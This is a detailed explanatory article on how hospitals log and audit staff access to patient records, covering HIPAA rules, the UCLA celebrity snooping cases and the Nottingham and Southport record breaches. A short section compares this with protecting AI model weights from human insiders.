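# Auditing staff access to patient records: how hospitals catch snooping employees, and what it teaches about insiders with access to AI model weights

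## How hospitals grant and record access to patient records

Hospitals keep each patient's history, test results, prescriptions and notes in an electronic health record, a computer system that thousands of employees share. Nurses, pharmacists and billing clerks log in with personal accounts, which usually give them access to the records of far more patients than they will ever deal with. Anyone with lawful access to the system is an authorized user. Some authorized users look up a neighbor, a former spouse or a celebrity, as employees of UCLA's hospitals in Los Angeles did. Viewing a record without a work reason, through an account that permits it, is called snooping. An authorized user who misuses access in this way is an insider, and passwords don't stop insiders because they already have valid accounts.

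Hospitals rely instead on the access log (also called an audit log or audit trail), which automatically records who opened which patient record, when, and what they did there. Staff can open records first, and a person or a program later checks the log for accesses that look wrong. The hospital disciplines anyone who had no reason to look.

### Why so many people have access

An anesthesiologist preparing for surgery needs to know the patient's allergies, any drugs that might interact, and whether the family has a history of malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous inherited reaction to some anesthetics. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these among the information anesthesiologists get from the electronic record. An unconscious patient cannot supply this information, and a doctor who first meets that patient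 at two in the morning will not be on any list of the people treating them.

Even without emergencies, a hospital would find it hard to list in advance everyone who will need a patient's record. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, studied four months of access logs from the newborn intensive-care unit of a large academic medical center. They found that 3,303 health care workers, about one in seven of all the workers in the center's record system, had done something in the records of just 382 patients. These workers included nurses, newborn specialists, trainee doctors, respiratory therapists, consultants and support staff. On the day of a weekday admission, an average of 11.6 stretches of activity an hour overlapped with a colleague's in the same baby's record. The study was about teamwork and did not check whether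 each worker had a proper reason to use the record, so some of the 3,303 may have been snooping.

Access controls that keep out snoopers sometimes also block staff who need a record. A doctor may then treat a patient without knowing about an allergy, or a nurse may lose minutes phoning for permission. Snooping does harm too, and a snooper can't be made to forget what they read, but the hospital can at least find and fire them. Hospitals have mostly decided that locking out a doctor is worse, which is reasonable only if they do catch the snoopers.

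American regulators took the same position. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) drafted a security rule for health records with access controls based on the user's role, the user's identity or the context. The final version, whose preamble Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations* reproduces, prescribes none of these, but it does require a unique identifier for each user and a procedure for reaching records in an emergency.

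### What a log line shows

Li and colleagues print sample lines from the log of Epic, a widely used record system, with letters and numbers in place of names. Here are six of them:

| Time | User | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5/2020, 2:14:25 | A | 1 | Flowsheets data saved |
| 4/5/2020, 2:15:00 | A | 1 | Chart review: encounters tab selected |
| 4/5/2020, 2:22:23 | A | 1 | Chart review: medications tab selected |
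| 12/3/2020, 06:31:27 | B | 2 | Visit navigator template loaded |
| 12/3/2020, 06:33:11 | B | 2 | Snapshot report viewed |
| 12/3/2020, 06:37:33 | B | 2 | Chart review: results |

According to these lines, account A saved data to patient 1's flowsheet, the running chart of measurements such as pulse and breathing, and then spent about eight minutes in that patient's past encounters, orders and medications. Account B also spent eight minutes in a record, reading a summary, notes, results and orders.

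An investigator would find A easier to clear, because A added something to the chart, which a snooper has little reason to do. B only read the chart, and in a log that looks the same whether the reader is snooping or is a specialist reading up on a patient before the morning round.

Access logs generally don't record why an employee opened a patient's record, though the reason would settle whether the access was proper. In 2010, HHS asked hospitals and others about their systems. According to its summary in the Federal Register (2011), most of those who answered on the point said that logs kept at least the user, the record, the date, the time and the part of the record on screen. Most systems did not capture the purpose, which would have required an extra step from staff every time. Logs have not changed much in this respect. The list that Tewfik and colleagues give covers who used the system,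 when, from where and what they did, including printing, but not why.

Access logs also have smaller gaps. They identify the account that opened a record, but not the person at the keyboard. Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, mention that when a physician steps away to see a patient and leaves the session open, the log overstates the time spent in the record. Anyone who sits down at that screen acts under the physician's name. When someone has several windows open, the log understates the time. Tewfik and colleagues add that vendors record different things in different detail, and that researchers have found inaccuracies of varying size in the logs. Logs cannot show what happens to information after it leaves the screen, whether a snooper remembers it or photographs it with a phone.

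The logs are also very large. In one unit of one hospital, the 382 newborns' records accumulated 2,840,249 logged actions in four months, or more than 7,400 each. A reviewer who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 99 working days to read them all, which is more working days than there are in four months.

### Controls before and after the look

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides a useful catalog of the available controls in *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, last revised in July 2026. IG stands for information governance, the job of protecting confidentiality in hospitals and clinics.

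Role-based access limits each account to the records that the person's job requires. A hospital can use it to keep a billing clerk out of therapy notes, and must update it as people change jobs or leave. But roles are based on the kind of work someone does and rarely on which patients they treat. A nurse on a newborn unit may need any baby's record during a shift, so the role gives access to all of them, including the record of the nurse's ex-husband's baby. For the most sensitive material, such as sexual health data, the NHS suggests using separate systems with tighter restrictions or masking parts of the record.

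Break-the-glass controls, named after the fire alarm, make staff choose or type a reason before they open a restricted record or the record of a patient outside their team's care. The system then flags the access for review. A doctor in an emergency can still get in by giving a reason. This is the one common control that records why someone opened a record, which the access log otherwise lacks. The reason is only the user's own word, but a snooper who types "treatment" has to lie, and a reviewer can check the lie against the appointment book. The prompt does little unless someone reviews these overrides afterwards, as the NHS tells organizations to do.

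Both controls act before a staff member opens a record. Afterwards, the hospital can review its access log either routinely or in response to a complaint, a tip or a news event. The second kind, a reactive audit, is easier because the reviewer already has a specific question, such as whether the patient's cousin in radiology opened the record. The reviewer pulls the log entries for one patient or one employee and asks about the unusual ones. The weakness of a reactive audit is that somebody must first suspect something, and patients usually cannot know that a stranger read their chart.

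Proactive monitoring means reading the log without waiting for a complaint, by sampling, by fixed rules or by software. The NHS describes spot checks on one employee's activity, checks on who has opened the record of a locally or nationally known patient, and live alerts while the access is happening. Its list of warning signs includes users who open:

- their own record, or a colleague's
- the record of a relative, or of someone who lives nearby
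- the record of someone who has died, or one that has been inactive for over a year
- an unusually high number of records for that user

Few of these signs can be found in the log alone. To learn that a user lives near a patient, the hospital has to join the log to staff files and addresses. Many legitimate uses of records also show these signs. In a small town most of the staff live near most of the patients, and a clerk may need to open a dead patient's record because of a coroner's query or an unpaid bill. The NHS acknowledges that manual audits are hard at this scale and asks organizations to put the riskier records first.

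### What HIPAA requires and what it leaves open

In the United States, hospitals' duties to control and record access to patient records come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Under HIPAA, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule, which its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces. Section numbers refer to title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as the eCFR.

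| Section | Duty | What the hospital decides |
|---|---|---|
| 164.312(a)(2)(i)–(ii) | Give each user a unique identifier; have a procedure for emergency access | The form of the procedure |
| 164.312(b) | Audit controls: mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding patient data | Which events to log, in what detail, with what tools |
| 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) | Regularly review records of system activity | How often, which records, who reads them |
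| 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(C) and 164.530(e) | Apply appropriate sanctions to staff who break the security or privacy policies | What counts as appropriate |
| 164.528 | Give patients, on request, an accounting of certain disclosures | Very little; the rule fixes the contents |

The right-hand column is long because HHS deliberately kept the Security Rule neutral about technology so that it would not go out of date. As a result, the rule is vague at the point that matters most for snooping, the word "regularly." A hospital that runs software over every access each night can say that it reviews its log regularly, and so can one that checks twenty records every quarter. What hospitals do in practice is a separate question, which inspectors and researchers have examined.

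Hospitals' own policies do not always add detail to the federal rules. Stanford University's *HIPAA Security* policy on audit controls closely follows the federal wording, requiring the university's health units to have mechanisms that record and examine system activity. It does not cover the university's affiliated hospitals, Stanford Health Care and Stanford Medicine Children's Health, which have their own policies.

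The Privacy Rule's general limit is the "minimum necessary" standard, under which hospitals should use, disclose or request only as much patient information as they need for the purpose. According to HHS's *Request for Information on Modifying HIPAA Rules To Improve Coordinated Care* (2018), the standard does not apply to disclosures to health care providers, or requests by them, for treatment. This exemption makes sense for the anesthesiologist, but it also means that much depends on what counts as treatment.

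Under section 164.528, patients can request an accounting of disclosures, in which the hospital must list certain disclosures from the past six years, with the date, recipient, purpose and a brief description of the information. The rule defines a disclosure as a release outside the organization, so the list does not include snooping by employees. The hospital also need not list disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations. A patient can still learn of snooping through HIPAA's separate breach notification rule, which requires the hospital to write to people whose information has been breached, but only if the hospital discovers the snooping.

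### The access report that patients never got

In 2009 Congress tried to widen the accounting of disclosures through the HITECH Act, a law that promoted electronic health records. The act ended the exemption for treatment, payment and operations when a disclosure was made through an electronic health record. HHS asked for comments the next year and received about 170. More than 120 respondents warned of heavy administrative, staffing and financial burdens, and more than 80 saw little or no benefit to patients. Most of these comments came from the organizations that would have had to do the work. Over 90 of those organizations had received fewer than 20 requests for an accounting since 2003, and almost 30 had received none.

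Indifference among patients is one possible explanation, but the same comments suggest another. Some organizations reported that patients withdrew their requests once they realized that the accounting would leave out improper access by the hospital's own staff, which the law did not require it to include.

On May 31, 2011, HHS published a proposal in the Federal Register that would have given patients a right to an access report. The report would have listed everyone who had opened the patient's electronic record in the previous three years, including employees, with the date and time. Where the system held those details, it would also have described the information and what the user did with it, but it would not have given reasons for the access. HHS argued that the burden would be modest because the Security Rule already required hospitals to collect and review this information. The right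 was to begin in January 2013 for newer record systems and a year later for older ones.

Commenters overwhelmingly opposed the proposal, and speakers at a 2013 public hearing raised similar objections. Many commenters told HHS that their systems could not produce such a report and that upgrades would cost too much. Some said the report would not mean much to patients. In December 2018, OCR announced that it now agreed with the objections about burden and usefulness and intended to withdraw the proposal.

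The objection about capability was awkward for hospitals to make, because a hospital that cannot list who opened a single patient's record would struggle with the simplest reactive audit. But many hospitals ran several systems with separate logs, and staff had to assemble reports by hand, which is manageable for one patient's complaint but much less so for every patient who asks. The objection about meaning is stronger, since a list of several hundred unfamiliar names, without reasons, would frighten some patients and mean nothing to most of them. Still, patients know whom they are worried about, which no hospital has on file, and HHS had designed the report to let people find out whether a specific person had looked at their records.

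A final rule that grew out of the 2018 request was published on November 19, 2026 and takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule, among other changes, cuts the time hospitals have to give patients a copy of their records from 30 days to 15. Patients will get their records sooner, but this change won't help them find out who else has read them. *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026), from the law blog Inside Privacy, covers the main health-privacy rules on the federal agenda for the year and lists no rule on access reports.

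### The stalled Security Rule

The Security Rule may change too, though not soon. On January 6, 2025, HHS published a proposal that would replace much of hospitals' discretion with detailed requirements, which the law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) advisory describes as prescriptive and strict. The rule currently marks some measures, such as encryption and automatic logoff, as "addressable," so a hospital may adopt an alternative if it documents why. The proposal would remove that category, with limited exceptions.

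HHS had planned to finish its update to the HIPAA Security Rule by May 2026. In July it moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Lawyers at the firm suspect that only the less controversial parts will survive. In November 2026 the EHR Association, the trade group for companies that make record systems, was still objecting to the wording. It complained in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposed encryption and password standards refer to outside authorities without naming any.

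The delay to the new HIPAA rule may matter less for snooping than it seems. Much of the pressure for the rule came from the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the largest breach of health data in American history, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026). Encryption and better passwords defend against outsiders, but a snooping employee already has a password, and the system routinely decrypts records for them.

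### Model weights

AI companies have a similar problem with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission or the safeguards it applies to its customers. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, cannot lock the weights away, because researchers need them to test the model or train it further, engineers load them onto the servers that customers use, and security staff look after those machines. Like hospital staff, these people are authorized to access what the company most needs to protect, and a rule strict enough to stop every bad use would also stop a lot of ordinary work. A log can record that an engineer's account read the weights at 2:14 in the morning, but the company still has to find out whether the engineer was repairing a server or preparing to take a copy.

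## The UCLA cases and other American celebrity records

In mid-March 2008 the Los Angeles Times reported that UCLA Medical Center was firing 13 employees and disciplining 12 others for opening the records of the singer Britney Spears, who had stayed in its psychiatric hospital earlier that year. State inspectors, federal prosecutors and HHS spent the next three years investigating which other records UCLA's staff had read. For several of the episodes they uncovered, it is also known why someone searched the access logs, or why nobody did.

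### The Spears records

UCLA had found these employees before the newspaper did. CBS News' *Britney's Hospital Fires Nosy Employees* reports that the hospital's director of human resources confirmed the firings to the Associated Press. It is less clear why the hospital looked, but a routine check seems the most likely explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Snooping in records has a history at UCLA*, the hospital was checking the records of 72 high-profile patients every day to see which employees had opened them.

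The California Department of Public Health opened an inquiry after the article. By April the department and UCLA had counted at least 53 people, 14 of them doctors, who had looked at Spears's records on two occasions without treating her. The blog post *Doctors got off lighter in UCLA snooping case* (Dissent, 2008) relays that 18 of those who were not doctors resigned, retired or lost their jobs, but none of the doctors did.

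A random pick of 18 people from the 53 would have had about a one in a thousand chance of including no doctors, so luck does not explain the gap. According to California Healthline's *Doctors Get Less Severe Penalties Than Other Staff for Data Breaches*, UCLA's explanation was that a group of their peers oversees physicians, while other employees answer to human resources. Some doctors may also have had better excuses, which the counts would not show. UCLA did suspend nine physicians over the 2008 stay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-worker indicted in celebrity patient leaks*. Still, a doctor at UCLA that spring could see that doctors who were caught got suspended, while a clerk might lose a career.

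The same article reported that 14 workers had left over the 2008 stay. If that count and the total of 18 are both right, only about four people lost their jobs over the earlier occasion.

Spears had an alias while she was in the hospital. UCLA dropped it after her stay to keep all her medical information together, according to *13 more involved in file breach* (Ruth, 2008) in the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. An alias only stops people who don't know it, and it makes it harder for the next doctor to find the patient's history.

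### What UCLA already knew

UCLA had been catching snoopers since at least 1995, although officials described the Spears breach as an anomaly. James Duckstad, a former hospital assistant, told the Los Angeles Times that UCLA fired him and several others that year for looking up the records of colleagues and celebrities, including Tom Cruise. He attributed the snooping to boredom during the night shift. He said everyone in the hospital heard about the firings, and 13 years later people were still snooping. A former senior official told the newspaper that tabloids had paid some staff to look through records.

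One early case came to light after James Tenney, an administrative assistant in pediatrics, returned from leave in 2003 and thought his supervisor's questions about his health were oddly well informed. He asked for a printout of everyone who had opened his records, and it listed the supervisor and a senior doctor in the department. Tenney's colleagues then requested their own printouts, and another administrative assistant said the two had looked at the colleagues' records too. According to the employees' union, the supervisor and the doctor were responsible for training staff in the new federal privacy law.

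In an August 2004 letter to the union, a UCLA official admitted that the supervisor and the doctor had opened Tenney's records improperly. The supervisor stayed in the job for more than a year after Tenney's first complaint, and the doctor still worked at UCLA in 2008.

Tenney's printout was more or less the access report that HHS proposed in 2011 and later abandoned. The list of names was very useful to Tenney because he knew that his supervisor had no legitimate reason to open his chart.

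Huping Zhou, a researcher at UCLA's medical school, exposed a different weakness by reading patient records after UCLA had fired him. On October 29, 2003, UCLA gave him notice that it meant to dismiss him for poor performance. That night he read the medical records of his immediate supervisor and other co-workers. Over the next three weeks he accessed the patient records system 323 times, mostly to look at celebrities' records, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Ex-UCLA Healthcare Employee Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2010). Four of the readings he admitted to took place after his formal termination.

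The threat of dismissal can do little to restrain someone who has just been given notice. Closing Zhou's account on the day of the notice would have prevented all of it, without anyone reading a log.

### Farrah Fawcett's test

The actress Farrah Fawcett learned in September 2006 that she had cancer, and UCLA treated her. Stories about her condition kept appearing in the National Enquirer, a tabloid, within days of her appointments. Some were false, but she thought they had all started from something true. When she went in for an eye exam, for example, the papers reported that she was going blind. She told UCLA for months that the leak was coming from inside UCLA.

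UCLA's chief privacy officer told the Los Angeles Times that officials had monitored access to some of the hospital's records during Fawcett's treatment and found no breach (*Fawcett's cancer file breached*, 2008).

When Fawcett learned in May 2007 that her cancer had returned, she set a trap to find out whether UCLA was leaking her medical information. She and her doctor agreed to keep the news secret, and she told only a few relatives and friends, reasoning that if it came out, it had come from UCLA. The Enquirer had it within days, "maybe four," she recalled in an interview that the Los Angeles Times published two years later as *Farrah Fawcett*. The test was not airtight, since a few other people knew, but it was strong enough that UCLA opened an investigation.

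This time the hospital searched additional records systems and quickly found that Lawanda Jackson, an administrative specialist who had no part in Fawcett's treatment, had opened Fawcett's records more often than Fawcett's doctors had. Fawcett used an alias at UCLA, so Jackson must have known the alias.

So the evidence had been in UCLA's logs for months, in systems that its monitors were not checking. The state later dated the improper access to Fawcett's records from July 2006 to May 2007. Routine monitoring missed it for almost eleven months. The audit that followed Fawcett's complaint found it almost at once, because the complaint told the hospital whose records to search and gave it a reason to search everywhere.

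The log helped much less in finding out what Jackson had done with the information. UCLA reviewed her emails and work phone calls, found no sign that she had passed anything on, and took the inquiry no further. It did not tell the state, the police or the other patients whose files she had opened. UCLA Health later said this was consistent with state law. Fawcett asked for the employee's name, but the privacy official refused, citing a duty to protect employees. Fawcett's lawyers got the name after months of requests.

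Jackson resigned in July 2007 as UCLA moved to fire her. She told the newspaper the following spring that she had only been nosy and that "it wasn't for money or anything." Federal prosecutors alleged that the Enquirer had given her at least $4,600, in checks made out to her husband. She pleaded guilty in December 2008 to a felony charge of violating the privacy law for commercial purposes, and died of cancer the following March, before the court could sentence her.

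### From 61 patients to 1,041

California's inspectors learned in April 2008 that Fawcett was one of 61 patients whose records Jackson had opened without a reason. About half were celebrities or politicians, including Maria Shriver, the wife of the state's governor. By August the inspectors had raised the figure to 939 patients between April 2003 and May 2007.

Most of these had stayed hidden because Jackson used her supervisor's password, so anyone reading UCLA's log line by line would have blamed the supervisor. The inspectors connected Jackson to the files by examining her workstation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospital scandal grows*.

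UCLA had missed at least two earlier chances to catch Jackson. In 2004 it found that she had opened a fellow employee's file and gave her written counseling, evidently without checking what else she was opening. Late that year, representatives of two celebrities complained after details of their clients' hospital stays appeared in the national press. One representative said he had been told the information came from inside the hospital. The state later found that Jackson had been in both patients' records, and that a second employee had looked at one of those records twice in 2005. UCLA suspended the second employee in July 2008. The hospital's chief executive, David Feinberg, conceded that UCLA should have detected Jackson's violations "years ago."

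The number of staff involved also rose, because the state asked UCLA to find out who else had opened the files Jackson had opened, and each search found more people.

| State report, 2008 | Workers implicated so far | Where the new names came from |
|---|---|---|
| April | 53 | Spears's records, on two occasions |
| May | 68 | A check, at the state's request, of who else had opened the 61 patients' records |
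| August | 127 | Improper access between January 2004 and June 2006 |
| October | 165 | An internal audit at UCLA, covering the same years at its psychiatric hospital |

The May figure comes from California Healthline's *State Report Finds More People Involved in UCLA Data Breaches*, which counted 14 new people, four of them physicians. Ruth gave 13, ranging from physicians to a volunteer. UCLA attributed the October rise to breaches it had found and disclosed voluntarily, according to California Healthline's *State Concludes Investigation of Privacy Lapses at UCLA Hospitals*. The total was then 1,041 patients. Jackson alone had opened the records of 939, so if the two counts are comparable, Jackson accounted for nine in ten of the patients and the other 164 people had mostly looked at the records of a few famous patients.

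Finding people so late made it hard to punish them. Of the 59 workers whom the state added in August, only 24 still worked at UCLA. The hospital proposed to fire seven, suspend six for two to three weeks and warn eight, and it was still investigating the other three. Health Imaging's *More than 1,000 UCLA patient records improperly accessed* described all 165 workers as disciplined, which can't be quite right, since 35 had left before UCLA identified them.

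### Three employees in April 2008

In mid-April 2008, two nurses and an emergency room technician at UCLA opened the computerized records of a patient whom the state described only as a "well-known individual." UCLA had already warned its staff that it was cracking down. The firings over Spears had been in the national news for a month, and reporters were writing about Fawcett and Shriver that April. UCLA fired one of the nurses and gave the other two warnings.

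This is about as strong a warning as any workforce is likely to get, and three people snooped anyway. Publicity and firings therefore don't eliminate snooping, but we can't tell from this case whether they reduced it. Fifty-three people had opened Spears's records and three opened this patient's, but the two patients may not have been equally famous or interesting, and UCLA may not have searched the logs equally hard. Measuring an effect would require counting improper accesses the same way before and after the warnings, across many patients, and preferably comparing staff who had received a warning with staff who had not.

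The hospital also punished similar conduct differently. Three people did much the same thing in the same week, and only one lost their job, although the hospital had just promised to be strict. The effect of a punishment on everyone else, which researchers call general deterrence, depends on what colleagues expect to happen to them. A technician who heard about all three cases might have estimated a one in three chance of being fired if caught.

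Specific deterrence means discouraging the person already caught, and Jackson is the clearest example of its failure at UCLA. She received written counseling in 2004 and kept opening records until 2007. Her case is little evidence about firm punishment, which she did not get, but it does suggest that a hospital should keep checking the log of anyone it has caught once. That would have taken little work in her case, though her borrowed password would have hidden much of what she did.

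### Prosecutions, fines and the federal settlement

Zhou pleaded guilty in January 2010 to four misdemeanors, and in April, more than six years after he read the records, a judge sentenced him to four months in prison. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had used the information improperly or tried to sell it. They described him as the first person in the country to go to prison for misdemeanor HIPAA offenses that involved only reading records.

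Criminal cases like these were very rare. When a grand jury indicted Jackson in April 2008, the government had received about 34,000 complaints of privacy violations in five years and had prosecuted only a handful of people. A nurse who opened a celebrity's chart out of curiosity had little reason to fear prison, but probably had good reason to fear being disciplined by the hospital.

California's lawmakers responded to the celebrity cases by allowing fines against hospitals that fail to protect patients' privacy. The bill, as it stood in August 2008, set fines of $1,000 to $250,000 for health care workers who viewed records unlawfully and $25,000 to $250,000 for hospitals. The California Hospital Association worried that the state would penalize hospitals for rogue employees even when the hospitals had taken proper precautions. A lawyer for the association had argued in April, in response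 to Jackson's indictment, that "if you get an employee like this, sometimes there's nothing you can do."

That defense is weak in UCLA's case, since the hospital had caught Jackson once and had received complaints about two of her other victims. A better objection is that the state fines hospitals for the breaches that are discovered, so a hospital that searches its logs thoroughly exposes itself to more fines. UCLA's own audit in the autumn of 2008 added dozens of names to the public count. Whether this risk discourages hospitals from looking depends on how much credit the state gives them for finding and reporting breaches voluntarily.

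The state used its new power quickly. By May 2009 it had fined Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Bellflower, near Los Angeles, $250,000 for failing to protect the records of Nadya Suleman, who had given birth to octuplets. In June 2010 it announced $675,000 in fines against five hospitals, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2010). Not all of the fines were for snooping; one hospital was fined $75,000 because an admissions clerk had let a visitor sit at his workstation and follow his work.

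Later fines took longer. The California Department of Public Health's *Breach of Confidential Patient Medical Information* lists each penalty with the date of the inspection findings that led to it. In 2015 the department was still penalizing St. Mary Medical Center in San Bernardino County over findings from September 2009. The hospital's current managers probably learn less about snooping than about paperwork from a fine that comes six years after the findings.

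Federal regulators began investigating later than the state. Their investigations started in June 2009, more than a year after the first newspaper stories, according to the agreement quoted in Dissent (2011), *UCLA Health System Pays $865,000 to Settle Celebrity Privacy Allegation*. They were responding to complaints made on behalf of two celebrity patients. OCR found that from 2005 to 2008 UCLA employees had also looked repeatedly at the records of many other patients without a valid reason. According to the law firm Hunton, OCR faulted the hospital itself for, among other things, failing to train its staff in the HIPAA rules and failing to punish employees who had opened records improperly.

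HHS's *Resolution Agreement* lists a settlement of $865,500, though the ABA Journal's *UCLA to Pay Feds $865K to Settle Celebrity Medical Records Snooping Probe* printed $856,500. UCLA also agreed to adopt privacy and security policies approved by OCR, train everyone who used patient records, punish offenders, and have an independent monitor check its compliance for three years.

### Later celebrity cases

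Snooping on celebrities continued after the UCLA scandal and the new state law, including at UCLA.

| Hospital | Whose records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente, Bellflower | Nadya Suleman | State fine of $250,000, reported in May 2009 |
| UCLA | The singer Michael Jackson, in connection with his death in 2009 | State fine of $95,000 in 2010 |
| Cedars-Sinai, Los Angeles | Patients whom the hospital did not name, in the week Kim Kardashian gave birth there in June 2013 | Five workers and a student research assistant fired |

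ProPublica reported both fines. The UCLA fine gives reason to doubt that the crackdown worked, because Michael Jackson died more than a year after the crackdown, when the hospital had already retrained its staff and begun asking users why they were opening a record.

Cedars-Sinai still had snoopers in 2013, though its controls had looked like a model for other hospitals. In 2008 it was reviewing access to ten times as many prominent patients' records as UCLA, and it let only certain employees open them. It also ran live alerts, and an on-screen notice warned that the hospital logged and audited every access. According to Nextgov's *Hospital where Kardashian gave birth axes workers for breaching medical records* (2013), five people had opened a single patient's record and a sixth had looked at 14. Three physicians from outside practices had given their user names and passwords to employees,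 so account sharing was part of the problem, as it was at UCLA.

The hospital had found and fired the six by the following month, while Jackson had snooped for four years. Tighter monitoring may explain the difference, but a hospital that has just had such a famous patient on its maternity ward would probably check its logs that week whatever its usual practice.

### The patients nobody was watching

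These cases show that a hospital can use its access log to identify an offender years later, if someone tells it where to look and it can work out who was using the account. They don't give the base rate, meaning the share of all accesses that are improper. There is no count of how many times UCLA's staff opened records properly in those years, and no reason to think that 165 is the total number of staff who opened them improperly.

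The figure is probably too low, because nearly every search began with a famous patient, a newspaper story or a request from the state. Hundreds of the 939 patients whose records Jackson opened were not famous. They had apparently noticed nothing, and their names came out only because she had also read Farrah Fawcett's file. A clerk who spent the same four years reading neighbors' charts would not have prompted a tabloid story or appeared on the list of 72. Tenney caught his supervisor without a famous patient drawing attention to the case, but only because the supervisor asked him indiscreet questions.

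The count also rose with each further search. Kathleen Billingsley, who ran the state's inquiry, said in August 2008 that whenever her staff thought they had dealt with one complaint, they came across something else. The department closed the investigation in October, barring the discovery of further breaches, just after the latest search had added 38 workers.

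## The British cases of 2023 to 2026: Nottingham, Southport and others

Two British hospital trusts, the NHS bodies that run groups of hospitals, each treated the victims of a notorious attack, about a year apart. At both trusts, staff with no part in the treatment opened the victims' records.

Snooping came to light much faster after the later attack. On 29 July 2024 a teenager with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, near Liverpool, and killed three girls. Within days a Liverpool trust ran its standard audit of who had opened the patients' records. The audit flagged 64 accesses, and the trust found that 48 were improper. It dismissed nobody and did not tell the patients for almost two years.

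In the earlier attack, in Nottingham on 13 June 2023, Valdo Calocane stabbed three people to death and then drove a stolen van at three others, who survived. All six went to the Queen's Medical Centre, part of Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust. The trust took 20 months to discover that its staff had been reading the victims' records, and by October 2026 it had reportedly dismissed 15 people. Manjeet Shehmar, its medical director, told the public inquiry into the attacks that the trust would not have known about the access without pressure from the victims' families.

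### What Nottingham relied on

*First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2025) describes a system much like the American ones. The trust, which employs about 19,000 people, gave staff access according to their role and did not limit it to particular patients. Its systems logged every access. Anyone who logged in to Careflow, the main patient system, saw a notice that "all activity is auditable," but no further warning appeared when they opened a patient's record. The other four core systems showed no warnings.

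The notice was accurate, since the trust could audit any access it chose to. But it did not do so routinely, and it took no special steps to protect or check the victims' records after the attack. Even receptionists at the hospital's main entrance could read clinical information, because the trust had given them the same access as ward receptionists.

### Four months from the first request to the discovery

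On 4 October 2024 another local trust, Nottinghamshire Healthcare, asked the hospital trust to search its logs. The bereaved families' solicitor had asked who had read the victims' records, and Nottinghamshire Healthcare wanted to know whether any of its employees working in the emergency department had done so. The hospital's data protection office spent three weeks asking for more details. It requested the search on 6 November and sent the results on 20 November. It closed the case on 29 November because the results showed no access by Nottinghamshire Healthcare employees.

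Those logs also included the hospital's employees, but the request had not been about them. When the data protection office sent the results, it asked Nottinghamshire Healthcare to get in touch if any hospital employees appeared in them.

In December Nottinghamshire Healthcare realized that one clinician worked for both trusts. The trusts' data protection offices and senior doctors then ran separate inquiries into this doctor at the same time, and neither group knew about the other. The senior doctors did not mention the attacks at first. The data protection office spent part of January trying to find out who managed the doctor, a temporary worker without a line manager.

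On 4 February 2025 the other trust's medical director raised the matter with Shehmar directly. Six days later the hospital's digital team produced logs showing that the doctor had opened the records of all three dead victims on 19 June 2023, during a night shift in another department. Shehmar then asked Jeremy Lewis, the trust's Caldicott Guardian (the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality), to check who else was in the logs. On 12 February Lewis went through the Careflow log and assessed whether each reader was likely to have helped treat the patient. The same day, he told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, that 20 to 30 accesses were probably improper.

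That was 131 days after the first request. The reading took about a day, and much of the remaining time went to correspondence about whose access to search for and who was entitled to ask.

The records belonged to three people whose deaths had been national news. UK data protection law covers only living people, so the ICO, the regulator that hospitals normally answer to, decided to take no further action. The hospital could still discipline its staff, and the police could still investigate under computer misuse law.

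### How the trust judged each access

The logs showed who had opened the records and when, but the trust had to establish why each person had done so. Each person's manager interviewed them using a six-page form, asking why they had opened the record, what they had done with the information and whether anyone had questioned them about access before. Five senior staff met twice a week to check the answers against the lists of people who had treated the patient, shift patterns and the person's job. If they could not verify an account, an outside investigator from Capsticks, a law firm with a human resources service, questioned the person again. Those with a case to answer went on to a disciplinary panel.

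*Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026) gives the results for the first 98 people who had opened the records of the three who died. The group accepted that 50 of them had a legitimate reason. It sent the other 48 to the outside investigator, and the trust later cleared nine. Up to 39 of the 98, or two in five, had therefore opened the records without a good reason, although the trust was still investigating four of them.

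This is a far higher share than a hospital would find in ordinary records. The three patients died on arrival or soon afterwards, so few staff needed to read their records, while many people were curious. The Liverpool figure of 48 out of 64 is higher still, but it counts accesses that an audit had already flagged as suspicious, whereas the Nottingham figure counts everyone the first search found.

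Some of the people who looked suspicious had good reasons that a list of treating staff would not show. The trust is a university hospital with 589 research projects open to new patients on the day of the attack, and it recruited 56 participants that day, so staff were screening records for suitable patients. Another clinician opened a record for teaching. Robin Hopkins, a barrister whom the trust hired to review all 50 cleared cases, found that this clinician had acted in good faith. The trust reminded the team that staff should not open a record for teaching unless they have treated the patient. Hopkins found no reason to reopen any of the 50 cases.

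The families were not satisfied. The trust refused to give them the confidential part of Hopkins's report, which named the staff, although it later supplied each person's role and the dates and times of access. One of the relatives, Dr Kumar, suggested that staff might have made up their justifications afterwards. That worry is reasonable because the interviews began 20 months after the attack. By then, honest staff might have forgotten why they opened a record, and anyone inventing a reason could check who had been on shift.

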